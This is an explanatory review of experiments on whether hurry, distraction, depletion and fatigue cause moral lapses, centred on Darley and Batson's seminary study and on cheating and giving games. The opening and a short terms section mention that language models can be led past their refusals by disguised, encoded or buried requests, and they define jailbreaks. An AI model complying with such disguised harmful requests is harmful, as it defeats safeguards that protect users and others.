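# Time pressure, cognitive load and depleted self-control as conditions for moral lapses

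## What is a moral lapse, and how do researchers put people under pressure?

A moral lapse is an act against a moral norm that the person still accepts. People who lapse often blame haste, distraction or tiredness. Psychologists have tested these excuses since at least 1973, when researchers watched whether hurried seminary students would stop for a man who seemed to need help. Economists have since added games in which people can cheat for small sums of money. A related question is whether language models, the programs behind chatbots, also lapse under pressure. They learn to decline harmful requests but sometimes comply when the request is disguised, written in an unusual encoding or placed deep inside a long input.

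*Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (Köbis and colleagues, 2019), a review of cheating experiments, opens with a customer who pays for a three-dollar coffee with a five-dollar note. The sleepy cashier mistakes it for a twenty and hands back 17 dollars, while the next person in the queue is already trying to order. The customer has 15 dollars too much and a moment or two to say so.

If she walks out with the money, she has lapsed if she would agree, when asked, that she ought to hand it back. This can happen even if the norm never came to mind. Philosophers discuss a close relative of this called weakness of will, but they usually add the condition that the person knows at that moment that she is acting against her better judgement. Keeping the money is not a lapse if she doesn't know the norm and thinks that a mistake at the till belongs to whoever benefits from it. It is also not a lapse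 if she knows the norm but rejects it, perhaps because she thinks coffee chains deserve no better. Finally, she may accept the norm, think the matter over and conclude that this week her rent comes first, in which case she is acting on a considered choice rather than lapsing.

Researchers have staged this scene in real restaurants, giving customers too much change. Azar, Yosef and Bar-Eli (2013), in *Do customers return excessive change in a restaurant?*, found that 128 of 192 customers in Israel did not return the extra money. When Procházka, Fedoseeva and Houdek (2021), in *A field experiment on dishonesty*, repeated the experiment in two Czech restaurants, 70% of 219 customers did return it. The Czech waiters were told not to try this on anyone who was on the phone or deep in conversation, and the researchers dropped two customers who never looked at their change. These exclusions make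 sense because a customer who misses the mistake has done nothing dishonest, but they also remove many of the people who could blame distraction. The researchers also cannot tell which of the customers who kept the money lapsed and which saw nothing wrong with keeping it.

Experiments on pressure avoid part of this difficulty by randomly assigning who faces a deadline. The hurried and unhurried groups should then contain about equal numbers of people who reject the norm or have never heard of it, so a clearly higher rate of cheating in the hurried group must come from the hurry. The extra cheating may still not be a moral lapse, because a deadline can also stop people from understanding the task.

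### Deadlines, memory tasks, self-control and fatigue

Time pressure is a deadline, or an instruction to hurry, that shortens the time for a decision. Many experiments combine it with a die-roll task, a cheating test in which people roll a die in private and earn money based on the number they report. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*, ran an online version. Participants rolled three times, reported only the first roll and earned one yuan per point. Half of them had 13 seconds for the whole task, and the other half had no time limit.

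Capraro (2019) points out in *The dual-process approach to human sociality* that experimenters can make people wait before answering but cannot make them answer by a deadline. Excluding people who miss the deadline makes the two groups no longer comparable, while including them means that some of the "hurried" group was not hurried. People can also take their time over the instructions and decide before the clock starts.

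Researchers impose cognitive load by giving people a second mental task while they make a decision. *Altruism, Fast and Slow?* (Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens, 2018), a review of experiments on giving, describes a typical design in which one group holds a seven-digit number in memory while deciding and the other holds a three-digit number. The digits occupy working memory, the small short-term store that people also need for thinking a problem through. Online participants can avoid memorising by photographing the screen. Isler and Yilmaz (2022), in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, addressed this by showing a pattern of dots only while the participant held down two keys at opposite ends of the keyboard.

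Ego depletion is the proposed drop in self-control after an earlier act of self-control. To produce it, researchers give people a demanding task immediately before the task they want to study. A common choice is the Stroop task, in which participants might see the word "red" in blue ink and have to name the ink color while resisting the habit of reading the word. The control group does an easy task instead. Researchers still dispute whether self-control is a resource that runs down with use.

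Mental fatigue is tiredness and reduced willingness to make an effort after long mental work. The procedure can resemble a longer version of a depletion study. Mangin, Audiffren and colleagues (2022), in *A plausible link between the time-on-task effect and the sequential task effect*, say that fatiguing tasks usually last more than 30 minutes, whereas depleting tasks may take only three to ten. In their experiment, people spent half an hour either doing 888 Stroop trials or watching a nature documentary, then squeezed a hand grip for as long as they could. Stroop performance got worse over the half hour, and people gave up on the grip sooner after the Stroop task than after the documentary. People whose Stroop performance declined more also tended to show a larger drop in grip endurance, but the correlation was only 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect match. People also found the Stroop task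 much more boring than the documentary, so it is hard to say how much of the decline was due to fatigue.

The 30-minute cutoff is a convention. *Approaches to inducing mental fatigue* (Goodman, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier analysis in which demanding mental tasks harmed later physical performance whether they lasted less or more than 30 minutes.

Researchers can also tire participants by cutting their sleep, without keeping them awake all night. *The effect of sleep on public good contributions and punishment* assigned people to a week of shorter or longer nights, then compared those who averaged at most 6.25 hours of sleep with those who averaged at least 6.75.

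### Intuitive and deliberative decisions

Researchers group these seemingly different treatments together because of the dual-process picture of the mind, in which a choice results from two kinds of thinking. Intuitive thinking is fast, effortless and automatic. Deliberative thinking is slow, takes effort and relies on working memory, and it can override an intuitive answer. A deadline, a string of digits to remember or an exhausting morning should all hamper deliberation and leave intuition alone, so many papers describe any of them as "promoting intuition". Capraro warns that speed and effort usually go with one kind of thinking or the other but do not define it, so a quick answer may still be a reasoned one.

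Köbis and colleagues pool 73 cheating experiments. Fourteen used deadlines, seven used memory load, and thirty used depletion, which here includes going without sleep or food. Eleven more prompted people to be intuitive, and the last eleven compared people working in their native language with people working in a foreign one. The pooled average therefore depends heavily on the depletion experiments and hardly at all on those using memory load. Researchers also don't all group these conditions the same way. Goodman and colleagues exclude sleep deprivation from their review as a confounding factor.

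The treatments are worth keeping separate because they affect people in different ways. A deadline limits time but leaves working memory free, while a memory task does the reverse. Depletion happens before the decision and reduces neither time nor working memory; if it works, it lowers the ability or willingness to resist an impulse. Fatigue also brings boredom, and lost sleep affects the whole body.

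A direct comparison by Isler and Yilmaz supports this. They gave 3,667 people five reasoning questions, most with a tempting wrong answer. (For example, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 pence, though most people think of 10.) Without any pressure, people got an average of 2.24 questions right. The harder of two memory tasks lowered this to about 1.9, and a five-second deadline lowered it to about 1.5, even though only 30% of the answers met that deadline. The deadlines, but not the memory tasks, also led to more plain mistakes, such as answering 9 pence, which is neither correct nor intuitive. People under a deadline reported relying less on reason, whereas people under memory load noticed no difference, so people may be more aware that their judgement is impaired when they are rushed than when they are distracted.

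The dual-process picture yields two opposed predictions about honesty, which Cheng and colleagues label "Will" and "Grace." On the Will account, people's first impulse is to serve their own interests and honesty takes effort, so pressure should make them cheat more. On the Grace account, their first impulse is to tell the truth and lying takes effort, so pressure should make them more honest. Köbis and colleagues note that impulsive students cheat more in their academic work, which fits the Will account. They also note that people answer more slowly when an experimenter tells them to lie than when told to tell the truth, which fits the Grace account.

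The second finding is weaker support than it seems, because people who lie on instruction face no temptation. Some dishonest acts also seem to take no effort. Someone who misreports a die roll has to make up a false number, but the customer with too much change only has to say nothing. Under the Grace account, hurry would still protect against some lapses.

### The statistics

The effect size d is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of individuals from their group's average. In the die-roll experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people with the deadline took an average of 10.44 seconds and the others 14.09. The difference of 3.65 seconds is about one standard deviation for the two groups together, so d is 1.00. The groups' average ratings of how much time pressure they had felt, on a scale from 1 to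 5, were 2.65 and 2.39, for a d of only 0.23. Goodman and colleagues follow the usual convention and call values below 0.2 trivial, those up to 0.5 small, those up to 0.8 moderate and anything higher large. In the reasoning test by Isler and Yilmaz, the five-second deadline had a d of 0.46 and the harder memory task 0.23. Some papers report Hedges' g, which is d with a correction for small samples.

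Researchers often use the odds ratio for outcomes that either happen or do not. In the Czech restaurants, 80% of the customers who received the larger sum in error returned it, and 62% of those who received the smaller one did. The odds of returning the money were 80 to 20, or 4, for the larger sum and 62 to 38, or about 1.6, for the smaller, which gives an odds ratio of roughly 2.5. People were only 1.3 times as likely to return the larger sum, however, because 80% is 1.3 times 62%. Meta-analyses, which combine many experiments into one average, tend to report the logarithm of the odds ratio, so that zero means no difference. Köbis and colleagues give a log odds ratio of 0.38 for one group of experiments, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.46. If 30% of people cheat without pressure, this implies that about 38% cheat with it.

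A result is "statistically significant", by the usual standard, if data at least this far from no effect would turn up less than 5% of the time when there is no effect. A non-significant result may mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to find one. The Bayes factor can help to distinguish these two cases. It is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. For example, suppose that honest people report rolling a six one time in six and that a group of cheats would report one half the time. If five people out of ten report a six, the probability of that result is about 0.246 if they are cheats and about 0.013 if they are honest, which gives a Bayes factor of about 19 in favour of cheating. If only two report a six, the Bayes factor is between six and seven in favour of honesty.

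The remaining terms help readers judge how far to trust a published number. Preregistration means that researchers file their hypothesis, sample size and planned analysis before they collect the data. Without it, a researcher who tests five unrelated outcome measures, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, has a 23% chance of finding at least one "effect" where none exists. Cheng and colleagues, for example, preregistered a minimum of 763 valid participants and ended with 764.

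Publication bias arises when a study's result affects its chances of being published. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined 68 studies of whether these treatments change people's judgements about sacrificing one person to save several. The average effect was g = 0.06. But small studies with results contrary to the favoured theory were suspiciously rare. Rehren used a standard method to fill in 17 missing results, which moved the average to −0.02, although such corrections rely on guesses about unseen studies.

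A multi-lab replication avoids the guessing because many laboratories run the same study to a plan fixed in advance, and all of their results are included. Pooling the results also gives a more precise estimate. One laboratory with 100 participants in two equal groups can measure d only to within about 0.4 either way, which is too imprecise to detect an effect of 0.2. Twenty such laboratories together can measure it to within about 0.09.

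### Terms for language models

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Safety training then teaches the model to decline requests that the training marks as harmful, and declining one is called a refusal. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it would refuse if the user asked plainly. Unlike a moral lapse, a jailbreak is defined by behaviour alone and doesn't require somebody who accepts a norm.

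## Did being in a hurry stop the seminary students from helping?

Being in a hurry probably did stop students from helping, although the evidence is a single small study that nobody seems to have repeated. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) sent 40 students from Princeton Theological Seminary past a man slumped in a doorway. Only one of the ten students who were running late offered help, compared with 15 of the other 30. The evidence is much weaker for the study's other famous result, that students on their way to give a talk about the Good Samaritan helped no more than the others. Those students in fact helped nearly twice as often, but the study was too small to tell whether this was due to chance.

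In the parable from Luke's Gospel, robbers leave a man half dead beside a road. A priest and a Levite, both with temple duties, walk past him. A Samaritan, to them a religious outcast, stops, binds his wounds and pays for his stay at an inn. Darley and Batson pictured the priest and the Levite as busy men with appointments to keep and religious matters on their minds, so they predicted that people in a hurry would help less and that thinking about religion and ethics would not make anyone help more. They also expected helping to depend on what religion meant to a person.

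### What happened in the alley

The study began with 67 students, who filled in questionnaires about their religious outlook. The researchers reached 47 of them by telephone and scheduled them for individual sessions on 14, 15 and 16 December 1970, between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m. to keep the light and weather similar. They later dropped seven students, four because they had become suspicious and three because the procedure had gone wrong.

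Each student read that the study was about the careers of seminary students and that he would record a three- to five-minute talk. Some had to talk about the parable, which they received in full, and the others about the jobs in which seminary students are happiest and most effective. Nobody could use notes, so all of them, hurried or not, may have been rehearsing as they walked.

After a few minutes an assistant explained that the building was short of space, drew a map to an office next door and sent the student off with one of three remarks. For students in the high-hurry group, he looked at his watch and said, "Oh, you're late. They were expecting you a few minutes ago." He told the intermediate group that the assistant next door was ready for them, and the low-hurry group that it would be a few minutes before anyone was ready but they might as well head over.

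The route led through an alley, where an accomplice of the researchers sat in a doorway with his head down and his eyes closed. He coughed twice and groaned as each student passed. The researchers wanted it to be unclear whether he was ill, drunk or even dangerous. If a student stopped, the man explained that he had a respiratory condition, had just taken a pill and only needed to rest.

The accomplice then scored the student from 0 to 5, without knowing which instructions the student had received. Students scored 0 if they did not notice that the man might need help, 1 if they noticed but did nothing, and 2 if they helped indirectly, such as by telling the assistant in the next building. They scored 3 if they stopped to ask whether he needed help, 4 if they insisted on taking him indoors, and 5 if they refused to leave him or insisted on taking him somewhere else, such as the infirmary.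 The accomplice could not always tell a 0 from a 1, so after the talk the researchers also gave students a questionnaire that asked when they had last seen a person who seemed to need help.

Popular accounts often simplify this design. In *Take Time to Be a Good Samaritan*, a summary on a Stanford University website, Lyons-Padilla describes 67 students who all prepared a sermon on the parable and were either hurried or unhurried. But 67 is the number who filled in the first questionnaire. The analysis included 40 students, of whom 19 were given the parable and more than half were in an intermediate group that her summary leaves out.

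Darley and Batson do not print the size of every group, but only one set of sizes fits their averages and percentages:

| | Low hurry | Intermediate | High hurry | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who helped (score of 2 or more) | 5 of 8 (63%) | 10 of 22 (45%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Average score, parable talk | 3.8 (5 students) | 2.0 (10 students) | 1.0 (4 students) | 2.3 (19 students) |
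| Average score, jobs talk | 1.7 (3 students) | 1.7 (12 students) | 0.5 (6 students) | 1.3 (21 students) |

Only four students were both late and on their way to talk about the Good Samaritan. The best-known detail of the study is that "on several occasions" a student in this position literally stepped over the man. At most four students could have done so, unless the count includes students from the intermediate group or some whom the researchers dropped.

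### How firm is the result for hurry?

Darley and Batson found that hurry had a statistically significant effect on both the 0-to-5 helping score and the number of students who helped. For the second comparison, they combined the low- and intermediate-hurry groups, in which 15 of 30 students helped, compared with 1 of 10 in the high-hurry group. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, also gives a significant result. If hurry made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time (p = 0.03).

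The margin is narrow, since p would have been about 0.14 if one more of the late students had stopped. The researchers also don't say whether they decided to merge the two groups before they saw the results. If the three groups are kept separate, an exact test gives a p of about 0.06. That test ignores the order of the groups, though, and hurry was significant again in the researchers' regression on all their variables together.

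The size of the effect is even less certain. Helping was 40 percentage points lower in the high-hurry group than in the rest. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of 14 to 66 points, but it is unreliable when only one person in a group of ten has helped. A method better suited to small groups gives 5 to 59 points, so being late may have prevented most of the helping or only a little of it.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the students who heard that they were late. The text of a teaching video from JoVE, a publisher of filmed experiments, makes the broader claim that "the more students were asked to hurry, the less helpful they were." The averages fall in that order, but the low-hurry group had only eight students, and the gap between its helping rate of 63% and the intermediate group's 45% could easily be chance (p is about 0.7).

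The groups are so unequal because a mistake in the random assignment put too many students in the intermediate group. Darley and Batson mention this in a footnote and point out that it worked against their prediction about hurry, which is true in the sense that it left few students in the two groups that differed most. They do not say what the mistake was. If it was connected with the day or hour of the session, the groups may have differed in more than their instructions.

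A direct replication, which repeats the same procedure with new people, would settle much of this, but nobody seems to have published one. Paul Bernhardt (2012) asked a mailing list of psychology teachers whether anyone had replicated the study. A colleague reanalysed the figures but did not know of a replication either. The JoVE video by Wills and Van Bavel of New York University re-enacts the whole procedure, but the results it plots are from 1973. Later experiments on time pressure and generosity can't replace a replication, partly because their findings contradict each other, as *The effect of time pressure and ego depletion on young children’s helping* notes.

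### Did the parable really make no difference?

Of the students who were going to talk about the parable, 53% helped (10 of 19), compared with 29% of those who were going to talk about jobs (6 of 21). The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.20 in an exact test, and about 0.11 in the researchers' own analysis of the 0-to-5 scores). Darley and Batson had predicted that the parable would not increase helping, and they counted the result as confirmation. They add that the results leaned the other way, and that the most accurate conclusion is that a reminder of the norm matters less than many people would expect. But a few lines later they write that thinking about the Good Samaritan "did not increase helping behavior", and others repeated that version. *Who helps the samaritan?*, a later experiment in which Christian students read kindly verses from the Bible or other quotations,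 describes the 1973 result as evidence against the idea that religion makes people more helpful.

The data do not support that reading. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 6 percentage points less helping with the parable to 54 points more, so the results are consistent with both no effect and a doubling of the rate of helping. If the parable raised helping from 29% to 53%, a study of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in three. An 80% chance would have required about 60 students for each talk. On the 0-to-5 scale, the parable group scored higher by about half a standard deviation (d is roughly 0.54), which is a moderate effect by the usual convention.

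The psychologist Anthony Greenwald challenged the conclusion that the parable had no effect in a comment published in 1975. A Bayes factor shows the problem. If the parable raises helping from 30% to 50%, the actual results are about three times as probable as they are if 40% of students help whichever talk they give. This comparison favours an effect because 30% and 50% are close to the observed rates. If the alternative instead allows each group to have any rate of helping, the Bayes factor drops to about 1.2, so the results hardly favour either side.

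The parable's apparent benefit also calls for caution. The parable group happened to contain more unhurried students and fewer late ones. If only hurry mattered, about 42% of the parable group and 38% of the jobs group would have helped, so hurry explains 4 or 5 points of the 24-point gap between them. The most striking number in the table, the average score of 3.8 for unhurried students with the parable, comes from five people. Given the averages, four of them must have helped, at least two with a score of 5. One of the three unhurried students with the jobs talk helped.

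A better-tested moral reminder has since failed. In 2008 Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely published an experiment in which 229 people first wrote down as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember or ten books they had read in high school. They then searched grids of numbers for pairs that add up to exactly 10. Two people, chosen at random, would earn $10 for every grid they reported solving. Half of the participants tore out their worksheet and kept it, so nobody could check their reports. In this half, people who had listed books reported solving 4.22 grids on average, and people who had recalled the Commandments reported 2.77. Participants who could not cheat solved about 3.1, whichever list they had written. The Commandments seemed to have stopped the cheating altogether, with a d of 0.48.

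Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories with 5,786 participants, following a plan the original researchers had approved. Their main analysis covered 4,674 people in 19 of the laboratories. Those who could cheat reported solving 0.11 more grids after recalling the Commandments than after listing books, with a 95% interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more. The original reduction of 1.45 grids is far outside that range. This is good evidence that the reminder made practically no difference to cheating. The seminary study, with 40 students, was too small to show that an effect was practically absent.

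Their result should also lower expectations for the parable, whose apparent effect was about as large as the one that disappeared and was based on far fewer people. It does not settle the matter, because taking money is different from walking past a sick man. A student who has just spent several minutes preparing a talk on a man lying beside a road has also had a much more direct reminder than someone listing commandments, only a few of which concern honesty.

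### Religious outlook and character

The first questionnaire measured three ways of being religious: using religion as a means to other ends, valuing it as an end in itself, and treating it as a quest, a continuing search for meaning in everyday life. None of them predicted who would help. Their correlations with helping ranged from −0.03 to 0.06, and those with the 0-to-5 score were also small. In a group of 40, a correlation near zero is consistent with a true correlation of up to about 0.3 in either direction, so the study could have missed a weak link.

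Among the 16 students who helped, Darley and Batson found that those who scored high on the quest measure gave more tentative help (a correlation of −0.53), while those who scored low were more likely to stay with the man whatever he said. Some of those who stayed had a plan, such as taking him for coffee or telling him about the strength to be found in Christ, and would not leave until he had asked them to several times. The man, who was the researchers' accomplice, grew panicky that the next student would arrive. Darley and Batson first called the persistent style of help rigid, then decided that "different" was fairer. They found the pattern by trying several analyses on 16 people, so it is at most a lead for further research.

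Philosophers have long used the null result for personality to support situationism, the view that circumstances shape behaviour much more than character does. Doris (2002), in *Lack of Character*, begins his argument with the seminary study, describing hurried passersby who step over a stricken person and unhurried ones who stop to help. However, three of the eight unhurried students did not help, and only a few students stepped over anybody. Each student also met the man only once, so the study can't show whether they had stable traits, which would appear as similar behaviour on many occasions.

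Readers of the study may overlook the situation and explain the students' behaviour by their character, a habit psychologists call the "fundamental attribution error". In *Swimming upstream against the fundamental attribution error*, Pietromonaco and Nisbett (1982) reported that people who were told about the findings on hurry and personality generalised from them only weakly.

### Why did the hurried students walk past?

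Darley and Batson give two explanations, for different students. In the interviews afterwards, almost all of the hurried students said that, on reflection, the man might have needed help. But many seem not to have realized this while they were near him. They saw a man in a doorway but did not see that he was in distress, or did not feel the sympathy that usually follows. The researchers write that, because of the hurry, these students did not realize they had "an ethical decision" to make. They compare this to what the psychologist Edward Tolman called a narrowing of the cognitive map.

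Other students seem to have understood and decided not to stop. They arrived at the second building looking aroused and anxious. The researchers point out that these students were hurrying because the experimenter, whom they had agreed to help, was depending on them. Stopping for the man would have meant letting the experimenter down, so the researchers write that "conflict, rather than callousness, can explain their failure to stop."

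The scores give a rough idea of how many students fit each description. The ten hurried students scored 7 points in total, and the one who helped must have scored between 2 and 4. That leaves 3 to 5 points for the nine who did not help, each of whom scored 1 if he noticed that the man might need help and 0 if he did not. So three to five of them noticed and four to six did not, which means neither explanation covers all nine.

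However, these scores rest partly on what students said later, and a student who felt ashamed had a reason to say he hadn't realised. The questionnaire also included questions about personal and social ethics, which may have led some students to see the scene differently in hindsight. The researchers do not report how many of the unhurried students who walked past had failed to notice, so it is impossible to tell whether hurry made students less observant, less willing to help or both.

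Whether these students had a moral lapse at all also depends on which of the two explanations applies. Seminary students presumably accept that they should help a sick stranger, so a student who recognised that the man was ill but was too preoccupied to think of this norm has lapsed. One who never took in that the man might be ill is closer to the restaurant customer who doesn't look at her change. Many of the hurried students seem to have been somewhere in between, since they had heard the groans and could describe the man afterwards.

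The students who felt torn between stopping and hurrying on are just as hard to classify, because their anxiety on arrival would look the same whether they had made a considered choice or lapsed. A student who weighed the two duties and concluded that the one to the experimenter came first made a considered choice, even if it was a poor one. It is hard to believe that many did so, since the experimenter stood to lose a few minutes and the man might have been seriously ill. A student who thought he ought to stop, but walked on because he could not bear to be late, is the clearest case of a lapse in the study.

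The assistant not only gave the late students less time but also told them that they were already keeping someone waiting. The low-hurry students learned that they would have to wait anyway, so they lost nothing by stopping. The difference between the groups therefore mixes haste with obligation. Batson and colleagues returned to the question of whether callousness or conflict explained the failure to help in a 1978 paper, *Failure to help when in a hurry*. Separating haste from obligation requires an experiment that changes the deadline without changing how much anyone else depends on the person meeting it. A deadline in a die-roll task comes closer to this, because nobody is waiting for the participant to report a number.

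## Do rushed or distracted people give and help less in other experiments?

In the few experiments that gave rushed or distracted people someone to help, they helped less than other people did. In money games, which thousands of people have played, being rushed or distracted makes almost no difference on average to how much people give away. These results can both be true because a game removes several of the reasons a hurried person might walk past a stranger.

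### Noise, phone calls and dropped books

Mathews and Canon (1975), in *Environmental Noise Level as a Determinant of Helping Behavior*, studied distraction by noise. In the laboratory, 52 men each sat in a waiting room beside an accomplice who seemed to be another participant. The experimenter then called in the accomplice, who dropped a pile of books and papers at the man's feet. In ordinary quiet, 13 of 18 men (72%) got up to help. With a steady hiss of 65 decibels, 10 of 15 did (67%), and at 85 decibels, 7 of 19 did (37%). The overall difference between the three groups fell just short of statistical significance, but the downward trend was significant.

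The second experiment took place on a quiet residential street. An accomplice lifted two boxes of books out of a car and dropped several of the books as a man walking alone approached. In half of the trials the accomplice wore a cast from wrist to shoulder, and in half a second accomplice ran a lawnmower without a muffler nearby.

| Passersby who helped | Quiet street (about 50 decibels) | Lawnmower running (about 87 decibels) |
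|---|---|---|
| Arm in a cast | 16 of 20 (80%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| No cast | 4 of 20 (20%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |

When the accomplice wore the cast, the mower reduced helping by 65 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 35 to 80. Mathews and Canon think that noise narrows people's attention to what they are already doing, so passersby hardly noticed the cast. This resembles one of the explanations for the hurried seminary students. A simpler possibility is that the men wanted to get away from the mower. Mathews and Canon reply that the men in the waiting room also helped less, though they could not escape the noise by staying in their seats. That is a good answer for the laboratory, but the drop there was only about half as large, so a wish to escape may explain part of the result on the street. The result with the cast does not show which explanation is right, since a man hurrying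 away from a mower might ignore a cast he had seen.

Samuels (1977) tested the attention explanation directly in her doctoral thesis at Canon's university, *The Effect of Noise Level on the Ability to Notice and Interpret*. She asked people to memorise twenty words that flashed up over a video of people walking along a hallway. The last person in the video dropped her books and struggled to pick them up. Viewers who heard noise at 85 decibels noticed as much about her as those who heard it at 65. The viewers who heard the louder noise also expected helping her to be less trouble, the opposite of what Samuels had predicted. Samuels suggests that her questions may have missed subtler signs that someone needs help.

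Unlike noise alone, a second task does seem to make people miss things. The review *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment in which people ran behind a researcher past three men fighting beside the path. In daylight, 72% of the runners with no second task noticed the fight, compared with 56% of those counting how often the researcher touched his head.

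Phone calls are a more familiar distraction. The magazine Discover quotes the abstract of *A preliminary examination of cell phone use and helping behavior*, in which a person with a large leg brace dropped a stack of magazines. Of the 33 people talking on a phone, 9% offered help, compared with 72% of the 29 who were not. Banjo, Hu and Sundar (2008), in *Cell Phone Usage and Social Interaction with Proximate Others*, also found that people on the phone were less likely to help. They suggest that a conversation uses up mental capacity, that callers expect attention, and that a phone gives its user a kind of private space. Only the first explanation involves cognitive load. The duty to the caller is much like the seminary students' duty to the experimenter waiting for them.

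### Children in a hurry

The most recent evidence on time pressure and practical help comes from *The effect of time pressure and ego depletion* (Zha, Chen and colleagues, 2025), in which 153 children aged four to six listened to a recording. Half of them heard an alarm, a countdown and a message that their ride was leaving in ten seconds and they needed to hurry. The others heard that their ride would not come for a long time. The experimenter then knocked over a box of crayons and said "Oh no!" Children scored 1 if they helped within 20 seconds without prompting, 0.5 if they helped only after the experimenter had started picking up the crayons, and 0 if they never helped.

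The hurried children scored 0.45 on average and the others 0.70, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. These averages do not show what share of the children helped. The drop was 0.26 at ages four and five and 0.23 at age six, and the difference between the ages was not significant (p = 0.98), so the figures do not support Zha and colleagues' conclusion that six-year-olds resist time pressure better than younger children.

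In their second experiment, 221 children first did a computer task. Half had to press a key whenever a wolf appeared but hold back if a rabbit followed it, which takes self-control. The rest only had to press for the wolf. The first group then averaged 0.45 for helping and the second 0.74. This time the difference seemed to depend on age. Among four-year-olds the averages were 0.22 and 0.70, but among six-year-olds they were 0.65 and 0.77, a gap that could be chance.

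Zha and colleagues take both results to mean that helping depends on deliberation. A simpler explanation for the first is that a child who believes the ride is about to leave has a good reason not to stop for crayons. As in the seminary study, the researchers made people hurry by giving them more to lose if they stopped to help.

### Are quick decisions more cooperative?

Money games avoid this problem because giving costs the same with or without a deadline. In a public goods game, each member of a small group receives some money and decides how much to put into a shared pot, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally. The group earns most if everyone puts in everything, but each person earns most by putting in nothing.

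In *The Effect of Ambient Noise on Cooperation in Public Good Games* (Diederich, 2014), 112 students proofread articles for 25 minutes, some to the sound of traffic, aircraft and a jackhammer, and then played ten rounds of a public goods game in quiet. The students who had heard the noise contributed less in every round, starting with 9.9 points out of 20 in the first, compared with 11.7 for the others. With only 28 groups of players, the difference was rarely significant in individual rounds. The noise group also had nearly twice the share of social science students as the other group, and these students may play differently.

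Research on time pressure in these games mostly goes back to a 2012 paper by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak, who reported that quick decisions are more cooperative. They suggest that cooperation becomes a habit because it usually benefits people in everyday life, where they meet again and care about their reputations. In their view, hurried players follow the habit, while those who stop to think realise that cooperating won't benefit them in a single anonymous game. In their main test of time pressure, the researchers told some players to decide within 10 seconds and others to think for at least 10 seconds.

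But 48% of the hurried players took longer than 10 seconds. In a replication by 21 laboratories, published by Bouwmeester and colleagues in 2017, about 66% of the hurried players missed the deadline, even though they could see a timer. Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018) point out in *Is intuition really cooperative?* that the original experiments, a later meta-analysis and the replication all show more cooperation under time pressure only if researchers exclude the players who broke the time limits.

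Critics object that excluding players who miss the deadline can create a false effect. Suppose that half of all players decide quickly and contribute 60% of their money, the other half decide slowly and contribute 40%, and a deadline changes nobody's contribution. Both the hurried and unhurried groups then average 50%. If the researchers drop the slow players from the hurried group only, its average rises to 60%, and time pressure seems to have added 10 percentage points. This worry is realistic because slow players do tend to contribute less.

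The analysis that includes every player deserves more trust, because excluding those who miss the deadline can produce an apparent effect where none exists. Including them can only dilute an effect of this kind. Defenders of exclusion argue that counting players who were never really hurried hides the effect, and they are right that it makes the effect smaller. If the deadline affects only the third of players who meet it, a true effect of 10 points among them would look like about 3 points in the whole group.

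A better solution is to get players to meet the deadline. Isler and colleagues let 935 people in Britain practise with the response slider beforehand and warned them that they would earn nothing from the game if they broke the time limit. About 90% of the hurried players then decided in time. Each player had 40 pence to divide, and the researchers tried out three versions of the instructions:

| Instructions | Change in contributions under time pressure | 95% interval | Players who understood the game |
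|---|---|---|---|
| Short, as in 2012 | +7.4 points | −0.2 to +15.1 | 43% |
| Short, with a calculator to try out | +4.8 points | −2.8 to +12.3 | 51% |
| Long and mathematical | −0.5 points | −7.9 to +7.0 | 32% |

With the short instructions, the researchers' rank-based test was significant whether or not they excluded the late players. They say they had expected no effect with the long instructions, which might make everyone think analytically. Across all three versions, time pressure raised contributions by about 4 points, with an interval from just below zero to about 8. This modestly supports the 2012 claim, and Isler and colleagues describe it as the first support from researchers outside the original group. Outside researchers had run 12 of the 27 experiments with time limits in the earlier meta-analysis, and none of those 12 found more cooperation under time pressure.

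In *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, Capraro and Cococcioni (2016) found the opposite with a tighter deadline. They argue that 10 seconds is plenty of time to think if players have already read the rules at leisure, so they gave players 10 seconds to both read the instructions and decide. In their game, two players each decided how much of their money to pass to the other, and the experimenters doubled whatever they passed. The hurried players passed on 11 percentage points less of their money than players who had to wait at least 30 seconds, a clear difference in a sample of 837.

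However, the 837 included only people who had answered every question about the rules correctly, and more of the hurried players had failed, which left 355 people in the hurried group and 482 in the other. Capraro and Cococcioni calculate that the 127 players "missing" from the hurried group would have had to pass on at least 60% of their money to make the result non-significant, when the average was well below 50%. That is unlikely but possible, because people who misread the rules may give money away believing it will earn them more.

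Capraro and Cococcioni think that people's first impulse is selfish and that the cooperative habit takes a few seconds to come to mind, which would reconcile the two findings. But the effect could also be so small that, by chance, some experiments find a positive effect and others a negative one.

### Giving money away

In the simpler dictator game, one person receives money and decides how much, if any, to give to another participant or a charity. The recipient has no say.

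Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, tested how time pressure affects giving in an experiment with 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Each person chose four times between keeping a small sum ($2.50 in the United States) and giving all of it to a charity such as UNICEF. Half had to choose within seven seconds, and the other half had to wait at least that long. The hurried group gave the money away in 44.1% of choices, and the group that waited did so in 46.3%. The 95% interval for this difference runs from about 7 percentage points less giving under time pressure to 3 points more.

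The seven-second deadline was strong enough to affect some choices. In a separate session with the same limit, people imagined winning money by drawing a coloured jellybean from one of two bowls. The larger bowl held more coloured beans but gave a worse chance of drawing one. Under time pressure, 34% of people chose the larger bowl, compared with 18% of those who had to wait.

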